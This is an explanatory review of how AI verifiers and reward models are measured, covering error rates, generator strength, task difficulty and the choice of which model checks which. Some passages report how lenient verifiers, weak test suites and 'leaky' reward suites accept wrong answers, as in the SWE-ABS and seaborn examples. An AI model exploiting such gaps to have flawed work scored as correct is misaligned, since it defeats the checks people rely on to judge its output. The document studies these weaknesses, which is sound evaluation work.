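# How verifier strength, generator strength and task difficulty interact in AI scoring models

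## What scoring models do and how their strength is measured

A scoring model, or verifier, is a model or program that judges the answers of another model, the generator, without seeing the correct answer. It outputs either a verdict (accept or reject) or a score for how likely the answer is to be right. Papers also call the generator the solver, policy or prover, and often call a trained verifier a reward model.

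Verifiers are useful because language models are inconsistent. A model draws its answer partly at random, so its answers to the same problem often differ, and a model that fails once may succeed on the tenth try. Coverage is the probability that at least one of N sampled answers is correct, and it climbs quickly with N. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, warns that many studies count a question as solved if any sample is right. This doesn't help a user, who receives only one answer, unless something picks out the correct sample. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that on MATH, a set of competition problems, samples from the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct reach 98% coverage, while their most common answer is right only about 43% of the time. For more than half of the problems, then, at least one sample is correct but the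 most common answer is wrong.

### Uses of a score

The oldest use of a verifier for language models is to pick the best answer from many samples. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school problem and returned the one their verifier ranked highest. This improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

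A score can also serve as the reward in training. The generator attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored well. Where a problem has a short known answer, a program can check the generator's answer and supply the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes learned reward models as a way to supplement such checks with partial credit or feedback on individual steps.

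Finally, scores are used to rank AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, counts a problem as solved if the system's patch passes a set of tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote harder tests in *SWE-ABS* and found that about one in five passing patches from the top 30 systems was wrong. The leading score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and the first-placed system dropped to fifth. A lenient verifier can therefore misrank systems as well as inflate their scores. Some verifiers are designed for both benchmarking and use as a training reward, including the model presented in *CompassVerifier* (2025).

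### One problem, four verifiers

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and replaces it with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which is 20% cheaper than their normal price of $10 each. How much does he save? The bundle costs $16, so the answer is 60 − 10 − 16 = $34. A generator overlooked the word "each", took 20% off $10 instead of $20 to get a bundle price of $8, and answered $42.

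An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole answer. To train theirs, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final number was right, and trained the verifier to predict that label. A solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning therefore counts as correct, a flaw they acknowledge. The outcome scorer that Zhang and colleagues tried on Tim's bill rated the wrong answer 0.999 out of 1. It was a discriminative verifier, which outputs a number directly without writing any text.

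A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a model to predict whether each step is correct. They scored the whole solution by multiplying the step probabilities. With made-up numbers for Tim's bill, a PRM might give 0.99 to the price of Netflix, 0.05 to the $8 bundle and 0.9 to each of the two remaining steps. The product is about 0.04, and the low second score shows where the solution went wrong.

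A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its checking and then gives a verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained one to go through a solution step by step and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks. On Tim's bill, it recomputed the bundle as $16, marked the step as wrong and gave the solution a score of 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues chose this example to show off the method. In a less flattering example from the same paper, the generative verifier gave a wrong answer to a competition problem a score of 0.438, while the discriminative one gave it 0.827. Many studies skip the training and prompt a general model to do the checking, which they usually call an LLM judge.

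A test suite judges code by running it. To use one here, the generator would have to write its method as a program that takes the prices and the discount as inputs. With the original prices, the program returns 42 instead of 34 and fails the test. But if the only test sets the price of Disney Plus to zero, the correct result is 60 − 10 − 8 = 42, which the faulty program also returns, so it passes. Real test suites have similar gaps. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a suite for the Python package seaborn that tested missing values only when both inputs had them, and so passed an incorrect patch.

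### Counting a verifier's errors

Suppose a generator produces 100 answers, of which 30 are correct. A verifier accepts 27 of the correct answers and 14 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 27/30 = 0.90. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 14/70 = 0.20. Many papers instead report the true negative rate (TNR), which is one minus the FPR, here 0.80.

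Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 27/41, or about 0.66. Someone who picks at random among the accepted answers will be right about 66% of the time, against 30% without the verifier. The difference, 0.36, is the verifier gain. Precision depends on the generator as well as the verifier. If only 10 of the 100 answers had been correct, a verifier with the same two rates would have accepted 9 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, for a precision of one third. In practice, the rates also change with the generator and the difficulty of the problems. Precision limits how often this kind of selection can succeed, even if more samples are drawn.

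Neither rate is enough to judge a verifier on its own. A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 1, but its FPR is also 1 and its gain is zero. Studies therefore often report balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and TNR, which is 0.85 in the example and 0.5 for the verifier that accepts everything. Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, penalizes a gap between the two rates and is 0 for that verifier.

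If the 100 answers all belong to one problem, and each new sample has a 0.30 chance of being right, coverage after N samples is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 0.83 for five samples and 0.97 for ten. The formula overestimates coverage for a set of problems that differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, its coverage at ten samples would be 96%. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

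Majority voting submits the most common final answer and needs no verifier. Suppose the 30 correct answers are all $34. That answer wins if the 70 wrong ones are scattered over many different sums. But if 40 of the wrong answers are $42 because they come from solutions that don't account for the word "each", majority voting submits $42, and drawing more samples won't correct the error.

Best-of-N submits whichever of N answers the verifier scores highest, so the verifier must score answers, not just accept or reject them. The verifier in the example correctly rejected 56 wrong answers, but best-of-100 still fails if one of the 14 it wrongly accepted has the highest score.

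Choosing a threshold turns a score into a verdict, and lowering the threshold can raise both TPR and FPR but never reduces either. To avoid depending on that choice, some studies report AUROC, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, so a verifier can have a high AUROC and still rank a wrong answer first.

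All of these numbers depend on knowing which 30 answers are correct. In an experiment, a procedure called the grader supplies these "true" labels. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used a program to compare final answers with a key, and a language model to catch correct answers that the program missed. A grader can also be wrong, and its mistakes affect every rate in the table.

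### What "strong verifier" can mean

Papers use the phrase in at least four senses, often without saying which.

The simplest measure of a verifier's strength is its size. Cobbe and colleagues built verifiers with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier.

Another measure of a verifier's strength is its solving ability, or how often it solves the problems correctly itself. Zhou and colleagues measured this by sampling 64 answers per problem from each of 15 models, and they defined a problem's difficulty by those models' average success rate on it. They point out that the habit of using the best available model as the verifier rests on the assumption that good solvers make good checkers.

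"Strong" can also refer to the computation spent on checking. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions per problem and scored them with a discriminative verifier. Scoring took 2% of the computation used to write the solutions. Checking each solution once with Heimdall, a generative verifier, took more than one and a half times the computation used to write them. Part of that difference is due to size, since Heimdall was built from a 32-billion-parameter model and the discriminative verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

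The table uses the last sense of strength, which is making few errors on a particular generator's answers. Only this sense describes what will happen to those answers, and the others predict it rather loosely. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 29 models judged individual steps in olympiad solutions written by leading models of the time. On a scale where random guessing earns 50, gpt-oss-20B had a balanced F1 of 70.93. Llama-3.3-70B, with more than three times the parameters, scored 18.37 because it accepted nearly every step. Running the same gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting reduced its score to 59.69. A low error rate on one benchmark also does not always carry over to another. At finding the first mistake in a solution, a 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 on an older benchmark but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*.

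### Whether checking is easier than solving

Most of this work assumes that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Cobbe and colleagues gave this as a reason to train verifiers. If it were false, a developer might do better to spend money on a stronger generator instead.

There is a theoretical case for the assumption. Anyone with a verifier can generate an answer by proposing candidates, testing each one, and stopping at the first that passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) concludes that the gap between verifying and generating lies in the computation this search requires, and that whether a cleverer method can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question, which remains open. The argument is weaker when the verifier makes mistakes, because the search may stop at a wrong answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual one, such as finding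 it easier to recognise a name on a list than to recall it.

Factoring whole numbers is the cleanest example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Checking that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding them from 8,051 alone requires a search. The computation needed for that search grows enormously as the numbers get larger, which is why RSA encryption can rely on the difficulty of factoring. When an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number in September 2026, the achievement was in coordinating computing capacity and involved no new algorithm, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). A computer can multiply the factors back together in a fraction of a second, and as a check on the product, multiplication has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0. Factoring may still get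 easier. Google DeepMind's AI agents reduced the cost of attacking 1,024-bit RSA keys, though Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure.

A long informal proof is much less promising. It has no final number to compare, and one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument, so the checker has to read all of it. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, recounts that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The AI-written draft was 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to post it. At five minutes a page, one reader would need about ten working years to read it.

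Translating a proof into a formal language such as Lean lets a program check every step, which removes most of this burden. People must still decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with machine-checkable proofs. The proofs filled 20.6 megabytes, while the statements that people still had to read filled only 55.6 kilobytes. But those statements contained 218 purpose-built definitions, and four weeks later experts were still arguing over what one of them meant. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and argue that AI-written mathematics will require more human attention than is available. They are mainly concerned with understanding, which a machine's verdict does not provide even when it is correct.

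The evidence on whether language models can check solutions more easily than they write them is mixed. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of expert labour, including several rounds of review, to label 200 olympiad solutions. That is about two and a half hours per solution, while one of the generators took at most 15 minutes to write one. Yet when three models judged their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was usually higher than the share they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as grounds for optimism, but the result is easy to achieve because a verifier that accepts every step already matches the generator's share. A model exceeds that share if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones.

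## Measuring a verifier across generators and difficulty levels

A verifier's error rates depend on the generator and the problems. A developer who measures an FPR of 0.3 on a small model's answers may therefore find that the same verifier accepts most of a much stronger model's mistakes. To measure how much each factor matters, an experiment has to vary the generator, the verifier and the difficulty separately. Zhou and colleagues did this in a large experiment, and their procedure is a good template for measuring a verifier.

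### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every verifier judges answers from every generator. Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as both verifiers and generators, which makes 225 pairs. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the fifteenth was GPT-4o. The problems were 2,347 maths questions ranging from grade-school to olympiad level, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions with up to ten options each, and 901 multiple-choice language-reasoning problems.

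The procedure runs as follows:

1. Each model answers each problem 64 times, which gives both the models' solving ability and the problem's difficulty score (the average success rate, so a low score means a hard problem).
2. From each set of 64 answers, the experimenters draw 8, with 4 correct and 4 wrong where the model has produced enough of each.
3. Every verifier writes out a check of every drawn answer and ends with "Correct" or "Incorrect". That comes to about 530,000 answers per verifier.
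4. The experimenters compute TPR and FPR separately, for each difficulty group and for each generator.

Step 2 balances the sample because a strong model gets almost everything right on easy problems, so a random draw would contain too few mistakes to measure the FPR. But balancing makes precision on the drawn answers uninformative, since about half of them are correct by design. The verifier in the earlier example of 100 answers, whose precision was 0.66, would reach 0.82 on a balanced sample. Zhou and colleagues therefore used all 64 answers to calculate verifier gain.

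### Harder problems and false rejections

When Zhou and colleagues split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, TPR rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest in all three subject areas and across the model families. FPR showed no clear trend. So on hard problems, verifiers rejected more correct answers but did not consistently accept more wrong ones.

Their explanation is that a verifier tends to solve the problem itself and compare answers. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses among six balls, two of which share a colour, and returning either of those two works, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o, as the verifier,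 counted only one particular ball as working, which would give 1/6, but it calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct answer.

A simple model shows why this habit would affect TPR more than FPR. Suppose a verifier simply solves the problem and accepts any answer that matches its own. If it solves the problem with probability *s*, its TPR is *s*. It accepts a wrong answer only if its own answer is wrong in the same way, so its FPR is (1 − *s*) × *m*, where *m* is the chance that two wrong answers match. In open-ended maths, *m* is usually small, so as problems get harder, TPR falls with *s* while FPR stays low.

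With fewer answer options, *m* is larger. If there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it matches a generator's wrong answer about half the time. Its TPR is then 0, its FPR is 0.5 and its balanced accuracy is 0.25, which is worse than guessing. With ten options, its balanced accuracy would be 0.44. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 0.5 on hard language-reasoning problems, some of which have only three options, and they explain it this way.

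To see how often this happens, they took 5,000 correct answers from each difficulty group and had GPT-4.1-mini search GPT-4o's checks for mistakes GPT-4o made when solving the problems itself. Such mistakes became more common as problems got harder, appearing in 39.1% of the false rejections in the hard group. That supports the explanation, but only for one verifier, and it leaves about 61% of the hard group's false rejections unexplained.

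Some of the remainder may not be verifier errors. The grader checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as correct. On a multiple-choice question that models rarely solve, many of the correct answers will be lucky guesses with poor reasoning. Rejecting one of these for its reasoning counts as a false rejection. These cases should be more common on hard problems, and the experiment doesn't separate them from real mistakes.

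The same models define difficulty and act as verifiers, which further complicates the results. A "hard" problem here is one that these models mostly can't solve, so the fall in TPR depends on how difficult the problem is relative to the verifier's ability. The same problem may be easy for a stronger verifier.

Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with a difficulty score that needs no answer key, and they found the same trends. They drew eight answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-3B and measured disagreement as the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum, log 8. The score is 0 if all eight agree, 1/3 if they split evenly between two answers, and 1 if all eight differ. Developers can use this score on unlabelled problems, but a hard problem will look easy if the model gives the same wrong answer all eight times.

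The lack of a trend in FPR is less certain than the trend in TPR. Strong generators make few mistakes on easy problems, so the wrong answers in the easy groups come disproportionately from weak generators, whose mistakes are easier to catch. This should lower the FPR on easy problems, and if the measured rate stays level, something else may be raising it. The correct answers to hard problems come mostly from strong generators, and verifiers accept those slightly more often. This should raise the TPR on hard problems, so it would make the measured fall in TPR with difficulty smaller, not larger.

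Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, also behave differently. When Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, TPR again rose on easier problems, but FPR fell. Most strong verifiers now reason at length, so it is safer to expect both false negative and false positive rates to increase with difficulty.

### Stronger generators and missed mistakes

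To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues judged them all on the same problems. They measured FPR only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, and TPR only on problems that every generator got right at least once. They then randomly picked one answer per problem from each generator, did this eight times, and averaged the results.

TPR was mostly above 0.7 and approached 1 for the strongest generators. FPR varied far more across generators. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B (reported as a TNR of 0.68) but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B (a TNR of 0.17). The pattern was similar in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier.

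One of their examples shows how this can happen. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but added up all of them, including the odd sums, and answered 1. Qwen2.5-72B found the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2 and answered 25/36, but made no other mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B went through that solution line by line and accepted it, even though it had solved the same problem correctly when checking Llama's answer. The model in which a verifier only solves and compares is therefore too simple, because the verifier may instead follow a solution that reads well.

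For broader evidence, they used GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 wrong answers for three kinds of surface-level error: contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its wrong answers contained such an error. This fits the explanation, but the generators also differ in many other ways. A more direct test would check whether verifiers miss more of a single generator's mistakes when the surface-level errors are absent.

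The shared problem sets are a sensible control, but the FPR set leans towards hard problems and the TPR set towards easy ones, so a reader can't combine the two rates to work out precision. Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the result. If the key to a problem is wrong, a generator that solves it correctly is marked wrong every time, so the problem will probably end up in the FPR set. A verifier that accepts the correct answer is then counted as making an error. This could inflate the FPR more for strong generators, because weak generators are more likely to give answers that really are wrong.

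Expert labels, such as those in *Hard2Verify*, avoid this problem. Pandit and colleagues broke down the results of three verifiers by generator. All three caught mistakes most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, with 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 was the stronger generator, with more fully correct solutions.

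Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a small check on newer models, using programs that passed the three or so original tests for a simple programming task but failed a larger set of about a hundred. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, tried to distinguish these programs from ones that passed both sets. On programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their AUROCs were 0.894 and 0.786, where 0.5 is chance. On programs written by the two judges, the AUROCs were between 0.59 and 0.64. Each judge did about as well on its own programs as on the other's.

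Zhang labels this comparison exploratory and draws no conclusion about frontier models in general. The small and large models' programs formed separate pools, and about 80% of the large models' faulty programs had no correct program for the same task to compare with. Some labels may also be wrong. In a separate audit of faulty-looking programs from the small model, only about 48% were actually wrong, partly because the larger test set sometimes rejected correct code. In the results, a correct program mislabeled as faulty can't be distinguished from an error that no judge can detect.

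Verifiers may also miss mistakes because they would make the same ones. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six vision-language models on questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. The researchers then had each model judge the wrong answers from all six, without being told which model wrote each one. They fitted a statistical model to estimate separately how lenient each verifier is, how easily verifiers accept each generator's mistakes, and what effect it has when the verifier and generator are the same model.

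All six models were more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts 50% of other models' mistakes would accept between 70% and 90% of its own. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. In the simple model above, this means *m* is close to 0.8 when a model checks itself.

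This own-error effect can't by itself explain the pattern Zhou and colleagues found, because it concerns only one of the 15 generators for each verifier, and FPR rose across many of them. But strong models may make similar mistakes. Another crossed study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), found that verifiers tend to accept wrong solutions similar to their own, which is one reason the choice of model family matters. The rise in FPR with generator strength is well supported, but it is still unclear how much of it comes from subtler mistakes and how much from shared ones.

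### Better solvers as verifiers

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, and the relationship was nearly linear in maths and knowledge questions. When Zhou and colleagues split the problems into narrow difficulty bands, they found this relationship only at medium difficulty. On problems that the 15 models solved 40–50% of the time, the correlation between solving ability and balanced accuracy was above 0.9. On problems they solved 10–30% of the time, balanced accuracy in maths levelled off at around 0.65, and in the other two areas it hardly changed with solving ability.

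On easy problems, a verifier's balanced accuracy rises in proportion to its solving ability until solving ability reaches about 0.9. Above that, verifiers with nearly identical solving ability can differ a lot in balanced accuracy. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. When both models solve nearly every problem, their solving ability can't be used to tell which is better at spotting a subtle mistake.

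The contrast between medium and hard problems is smaller than it sounds. In the medium band, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of the problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 0.75, while another model solved about 50% and had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. In a hard band, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but their balanced accuracy was almost the same. At the rate seen in the medium band, that gap in solving ability would have raised balanced accuracy by only about 0.03, which is difficult to distinguish from no gain with 15 verifiers.

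Results on stronger models suggest that the plateau is due to the limits of the models tested rather than the difficulty of the problems. Pandit and colleagues measured balanced accuracy on whole olympiad solutions and found 61% for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger models in the crossed experiment, and 90% for GPT-5.

The checking procedure also affects how well a model verifies proofs, so a model can do better than a plateau measured with one prompt. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares several ways of using the same model, gpt-oss-120b, to check proofs of Putnam competition problems while accepting at least 95% of valid proofs. A single prompted judge could meet this requirement only by accepting everything, so its false positive rate was 100%. Voting over 16 verdicts lowered the rate to 61.6%. A two-part procedure called OSVerify, with a proposer and a validator,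 reached 29.6%, and training the validator further lowered that to 10.4%. On a set built from twenty newer research-style problems, the corresponding rates were 100%, 64.1%, 42.0% and 37.7%.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer models. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Almost all of the difference came from accepting flawed proofs, which the small models did 13.3 percentage points more often than the large ones. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The paper calls accepting a flawed proof a false negative because it treats finding a flaw as the positive result.

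Prompts had larger effects than model size. One strict step-by-step prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because it led the model to reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues built a set of twelve checks from eight prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight checks approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the benchmarks, slightly ahead of the frontier models with a single prompt. Zhou and colleagues had tried three prompts with Qwen2.5-72B on maths and found the same trends with each. The two results are compatible because a prompt can substantially change a verifier's error rates without changing how those rates vary with difficulty or the generator.

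*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) isolates the verifier's contribution by changing only the verifier and keeping the candidate answers, the prompt and the selection rule the same. Small open models answered each problem four times, and the verifier checked the answers wherever they disagreed. With a stronger model as the verifier, accuracy on three benchmarks was 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points higher than with majority voting. When the generator checked its own answers, accuracy was 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points lower than with majority voting.

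The gain may be inflated on the altered problems in the test, because the same checker had helped to filter them and could solve them all. The filter doesn't explain the gains on the unaltered originals, which were 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points. The cause of those gains is less clear, because replacing the generator with a stronger model as the checker changes both the checker's ability and whether it is judging its own work. Jin and colleagues showed that judging its own work matters. Adding a third checker, a different model as strong as the generator, would separate the two effects.

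### What this means for selecting answers

If a verifier's two rates are the same on every problem, its precision on the answers of a generator with accuracy *a* is

*a* × TPR / (*a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR).

The table uses made-up numbers, with a TPR of 0.9 throughout.

| Generator accuracy | FPR | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
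| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

Zhou and colleagues found that verification produced the largest gains for generators of low to medium strength. Strong generators gain less because they have less room to improve and the verifier catches fewer of their mistakes. Very weak generators make mistakes that are easy to catch, but they produce few correct answers to keep.

A verifier can therefore bring a weaker generator close to a stronger one. On 181 maths problems that the models solved 70–80% of the time, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points ahead of Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead fell by about three quarters, to 2.5 points. Verification helped less over the full problem sets, where it mostly closed between 30% and 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. Accuracy after verification is the accuracy of an answer picked at random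 from those the verifier accepts, or the generator's ordinary accuracy if it accepts none.

On the same 181 problems, Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o works better as a verifier than as a generator. Alone, GPT-4o solved 95.2% of the problems, using 482 tokens per solution. When it instead filtered Qwen3-4B's answers, 95.4% were right, and GPT-4o used only 193 tokens per check. But Qwen3-4B's answers were already right 93.8% of the time without checking, so GPT-4o improved on that by at most 1.6 points in either role.

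Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found three conditions in which the smaller model was good enough: very easy problems, very hard problems and strong generators. In all three, however, the gain from either verifier was around 0.1 or less, so the smaller model was an adequate substitute mainly where verification had little benefit. On language-reasoning answers from the strongest generator, GPT-4o even accepted more of the wrong ones than Qwen2.5-7B did, although its higher TPR kept it slightly ahead overall.

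The likelihood ratio that Agrawal and colleagues use shows the problem with strong generators. It is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer divided by the chance that it accepts a wrong one, or TPR/FPR. At a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.32 gives a ratio of 2.8, so an acceptance nearly triples the odds that the answer is right. An FPR of 0.83 gives a ratio of 1.1, so an acceptance barely changes those odds. Overruling a majority vote is justified only if the ratio exceeds the odds for the majority's answer divided by the odds for its rival. If the majority's answer is right 75% of the time and the rival's 20%, those odds are 3 and 0.25, so the ratio must exceed 12.

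Zhou and colleagues tested a simple way for developers with some labelled problems to choose a generator or verifier. They split the problems in each difficulty band into two halves, measured balanced accuracy on one half and checked the choice on the other. With Qwen3-32B as the verifier, they selected the 2-billion-parameter Gemma generator for easy problems, the 9-billion one for medium problems and the 27-billion one for hard problems. Each was the efficient choice given the computation it used. When choosing verifiers, they selected Qwen2.5-7B for the hardest problems, where GPT-4o was barely better, and GPT-4o for slightly easier ones, where it was much better. So the range of difficulty where a stronger verifier doesn't help can be quite narrow.

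### Measuring a verifier for a new system

The models in the crossed experiment are now much weaker than the best available. Repeating the difficulty and generator tests with Qwen3-235B, a newer and larger model, gave the same trends in maths. The thinking versions of Qwen3 also accepted more mistakes from stronger generators, though the increase was less steep. Pandit and colleagues and Zhang also report results in the same direction, so it is reasonable to expect current verifiers to miss more of a strong generator's mistakes than of a weak one's. The individual rates, such as 83%, should not be applied to other models.

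Different kinds of verifier tend to err in different directions. Prompted judges mostly accept too much. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, write programs that check the work of AI agents, and every model's programs mostly erred by rejecting good results. The programs accepted between 3.7% and 20.8% of the bad results, but only 21.1% to 70.2% of the good ones. On tasks where the program had to check the final state of a system, the average true positive rate (TPR) was 27.7%. A team that measured only how many bad results were accepted would have missed this problem.

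Averages over generators can also mislead. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open models grade AI-written proofs as well as frontier models do, at 1–10% of the cost, though which one is best changes between samples and benchmarks. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried three cheaper judges for a benchmark and rejected them because they were either too inaccurate or biased towards certain models' proofs. These findings can both be true, because a judge may agree with human graders overall while being lenient towards one generator and strict towards another. Only a breakdown by generator will reveal such differences.

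A verifier should be tested on answers from the generator it will work with. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that planted mistakes, or mistakes from other models, are no substitute, because a verifier can catch those and still miss the ones its own generator tends to make. When the generator changes, the developer has to measure the verifier again and may have to reset the acceptance threshold.

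Measuring a verifier's false positive rate (FPR) on a strong generator takes many samples because few of the generator's answers are wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, 2,000 answers contain only about 100 mistakes. An FPR of around 0.5 measured on 100 mistakes has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, or more if many of the mistakes come from the same few problems.

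## Choosing which model should check which

A developer with a large model and a small one has to decide which should write the answers and which should check them. A 2021 OpenAI experiment favoured a large generator and a small verifier. Later studies favour a strong verifier, preferably from a different model family. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments held different variables fixed.

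### Small verifiers trained for one generator

Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately and found that final accuracy depended more on the generator's size. Verification still worked well when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. They suggest that a verifier may often use fairly coarse cues to tell a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones, without checking the reasoning thoroughly.

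The verifier learned from roughly 750,000 labelled solutions, all written by the generator. From that many examples, even a small model can plausibly learn what the generator's mistakes usually look like. Verifiers trained on too few problems didn't help.

A prompted verifier gets no such examples, so it depends more on its own ability to solve the problem. This is why that ability matters in the later studies, although Zhou and colleagues found cases where a strong prompted verifier helped little more than a weak one.

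The experiments also measured different quantities. Cobbe and colleagues compared the final accuracy of each pair, which is the generator's own accuracy plus what the verifier adds. Suppose a large generator is right 50% of the time and a small verifier adds 10 points, while a small generator is right 25% of the time and a large verifier adds 20. The first pair is more accurate, at 60% versus 45%, even though the large verifier adds twice as much. The 2021 result therefore shows which of the two models to enlarge. Finding the best verifier for a particular generator requires keeping the generator fixed and measuring what each verifier adds.

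### What verifier gain measures

Lu, Teehan and colleagues did this for prompted verifiers in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 21 post-trained models and 16 base models, which have had no further training after learning to predict text. The abstract gives this total of 37, but the description of the setup leaves out four Llama 3 base models. The researchers measured how well these four solved problems but excluded them from the comparison of base and post-trained models because they performed poorly. The main results come from the 21 post-trained models, which have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and each acted as both generator and verifier. The conference ICLR lists the same study as *Beyond Solving*, so the two titles don't count as independent evidence.

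The nine benchmarks are two sets of maths problems, four sets of knowledge and common-sense questions, and three sets of computer-generated puzzles. The puzzles are Sudoku grids, four-by-four matrix multiplications and small logic formulas that the model must make true.

Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain, the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy, to predict how much rejection sampling helps. In rejection sampling, the generator keeps answering until the verifier accepts an answer. They tested the prediction on all 144 generator-verifier pairings of 12 models, the three smallest from each of the four post-trained families. The generator had up to ten attempts at each problem, and if the verifier rejected them all, the last one counted. The predicted gains correlated with the actual gains, more strongly when the limit was ten attempts than when it was three.

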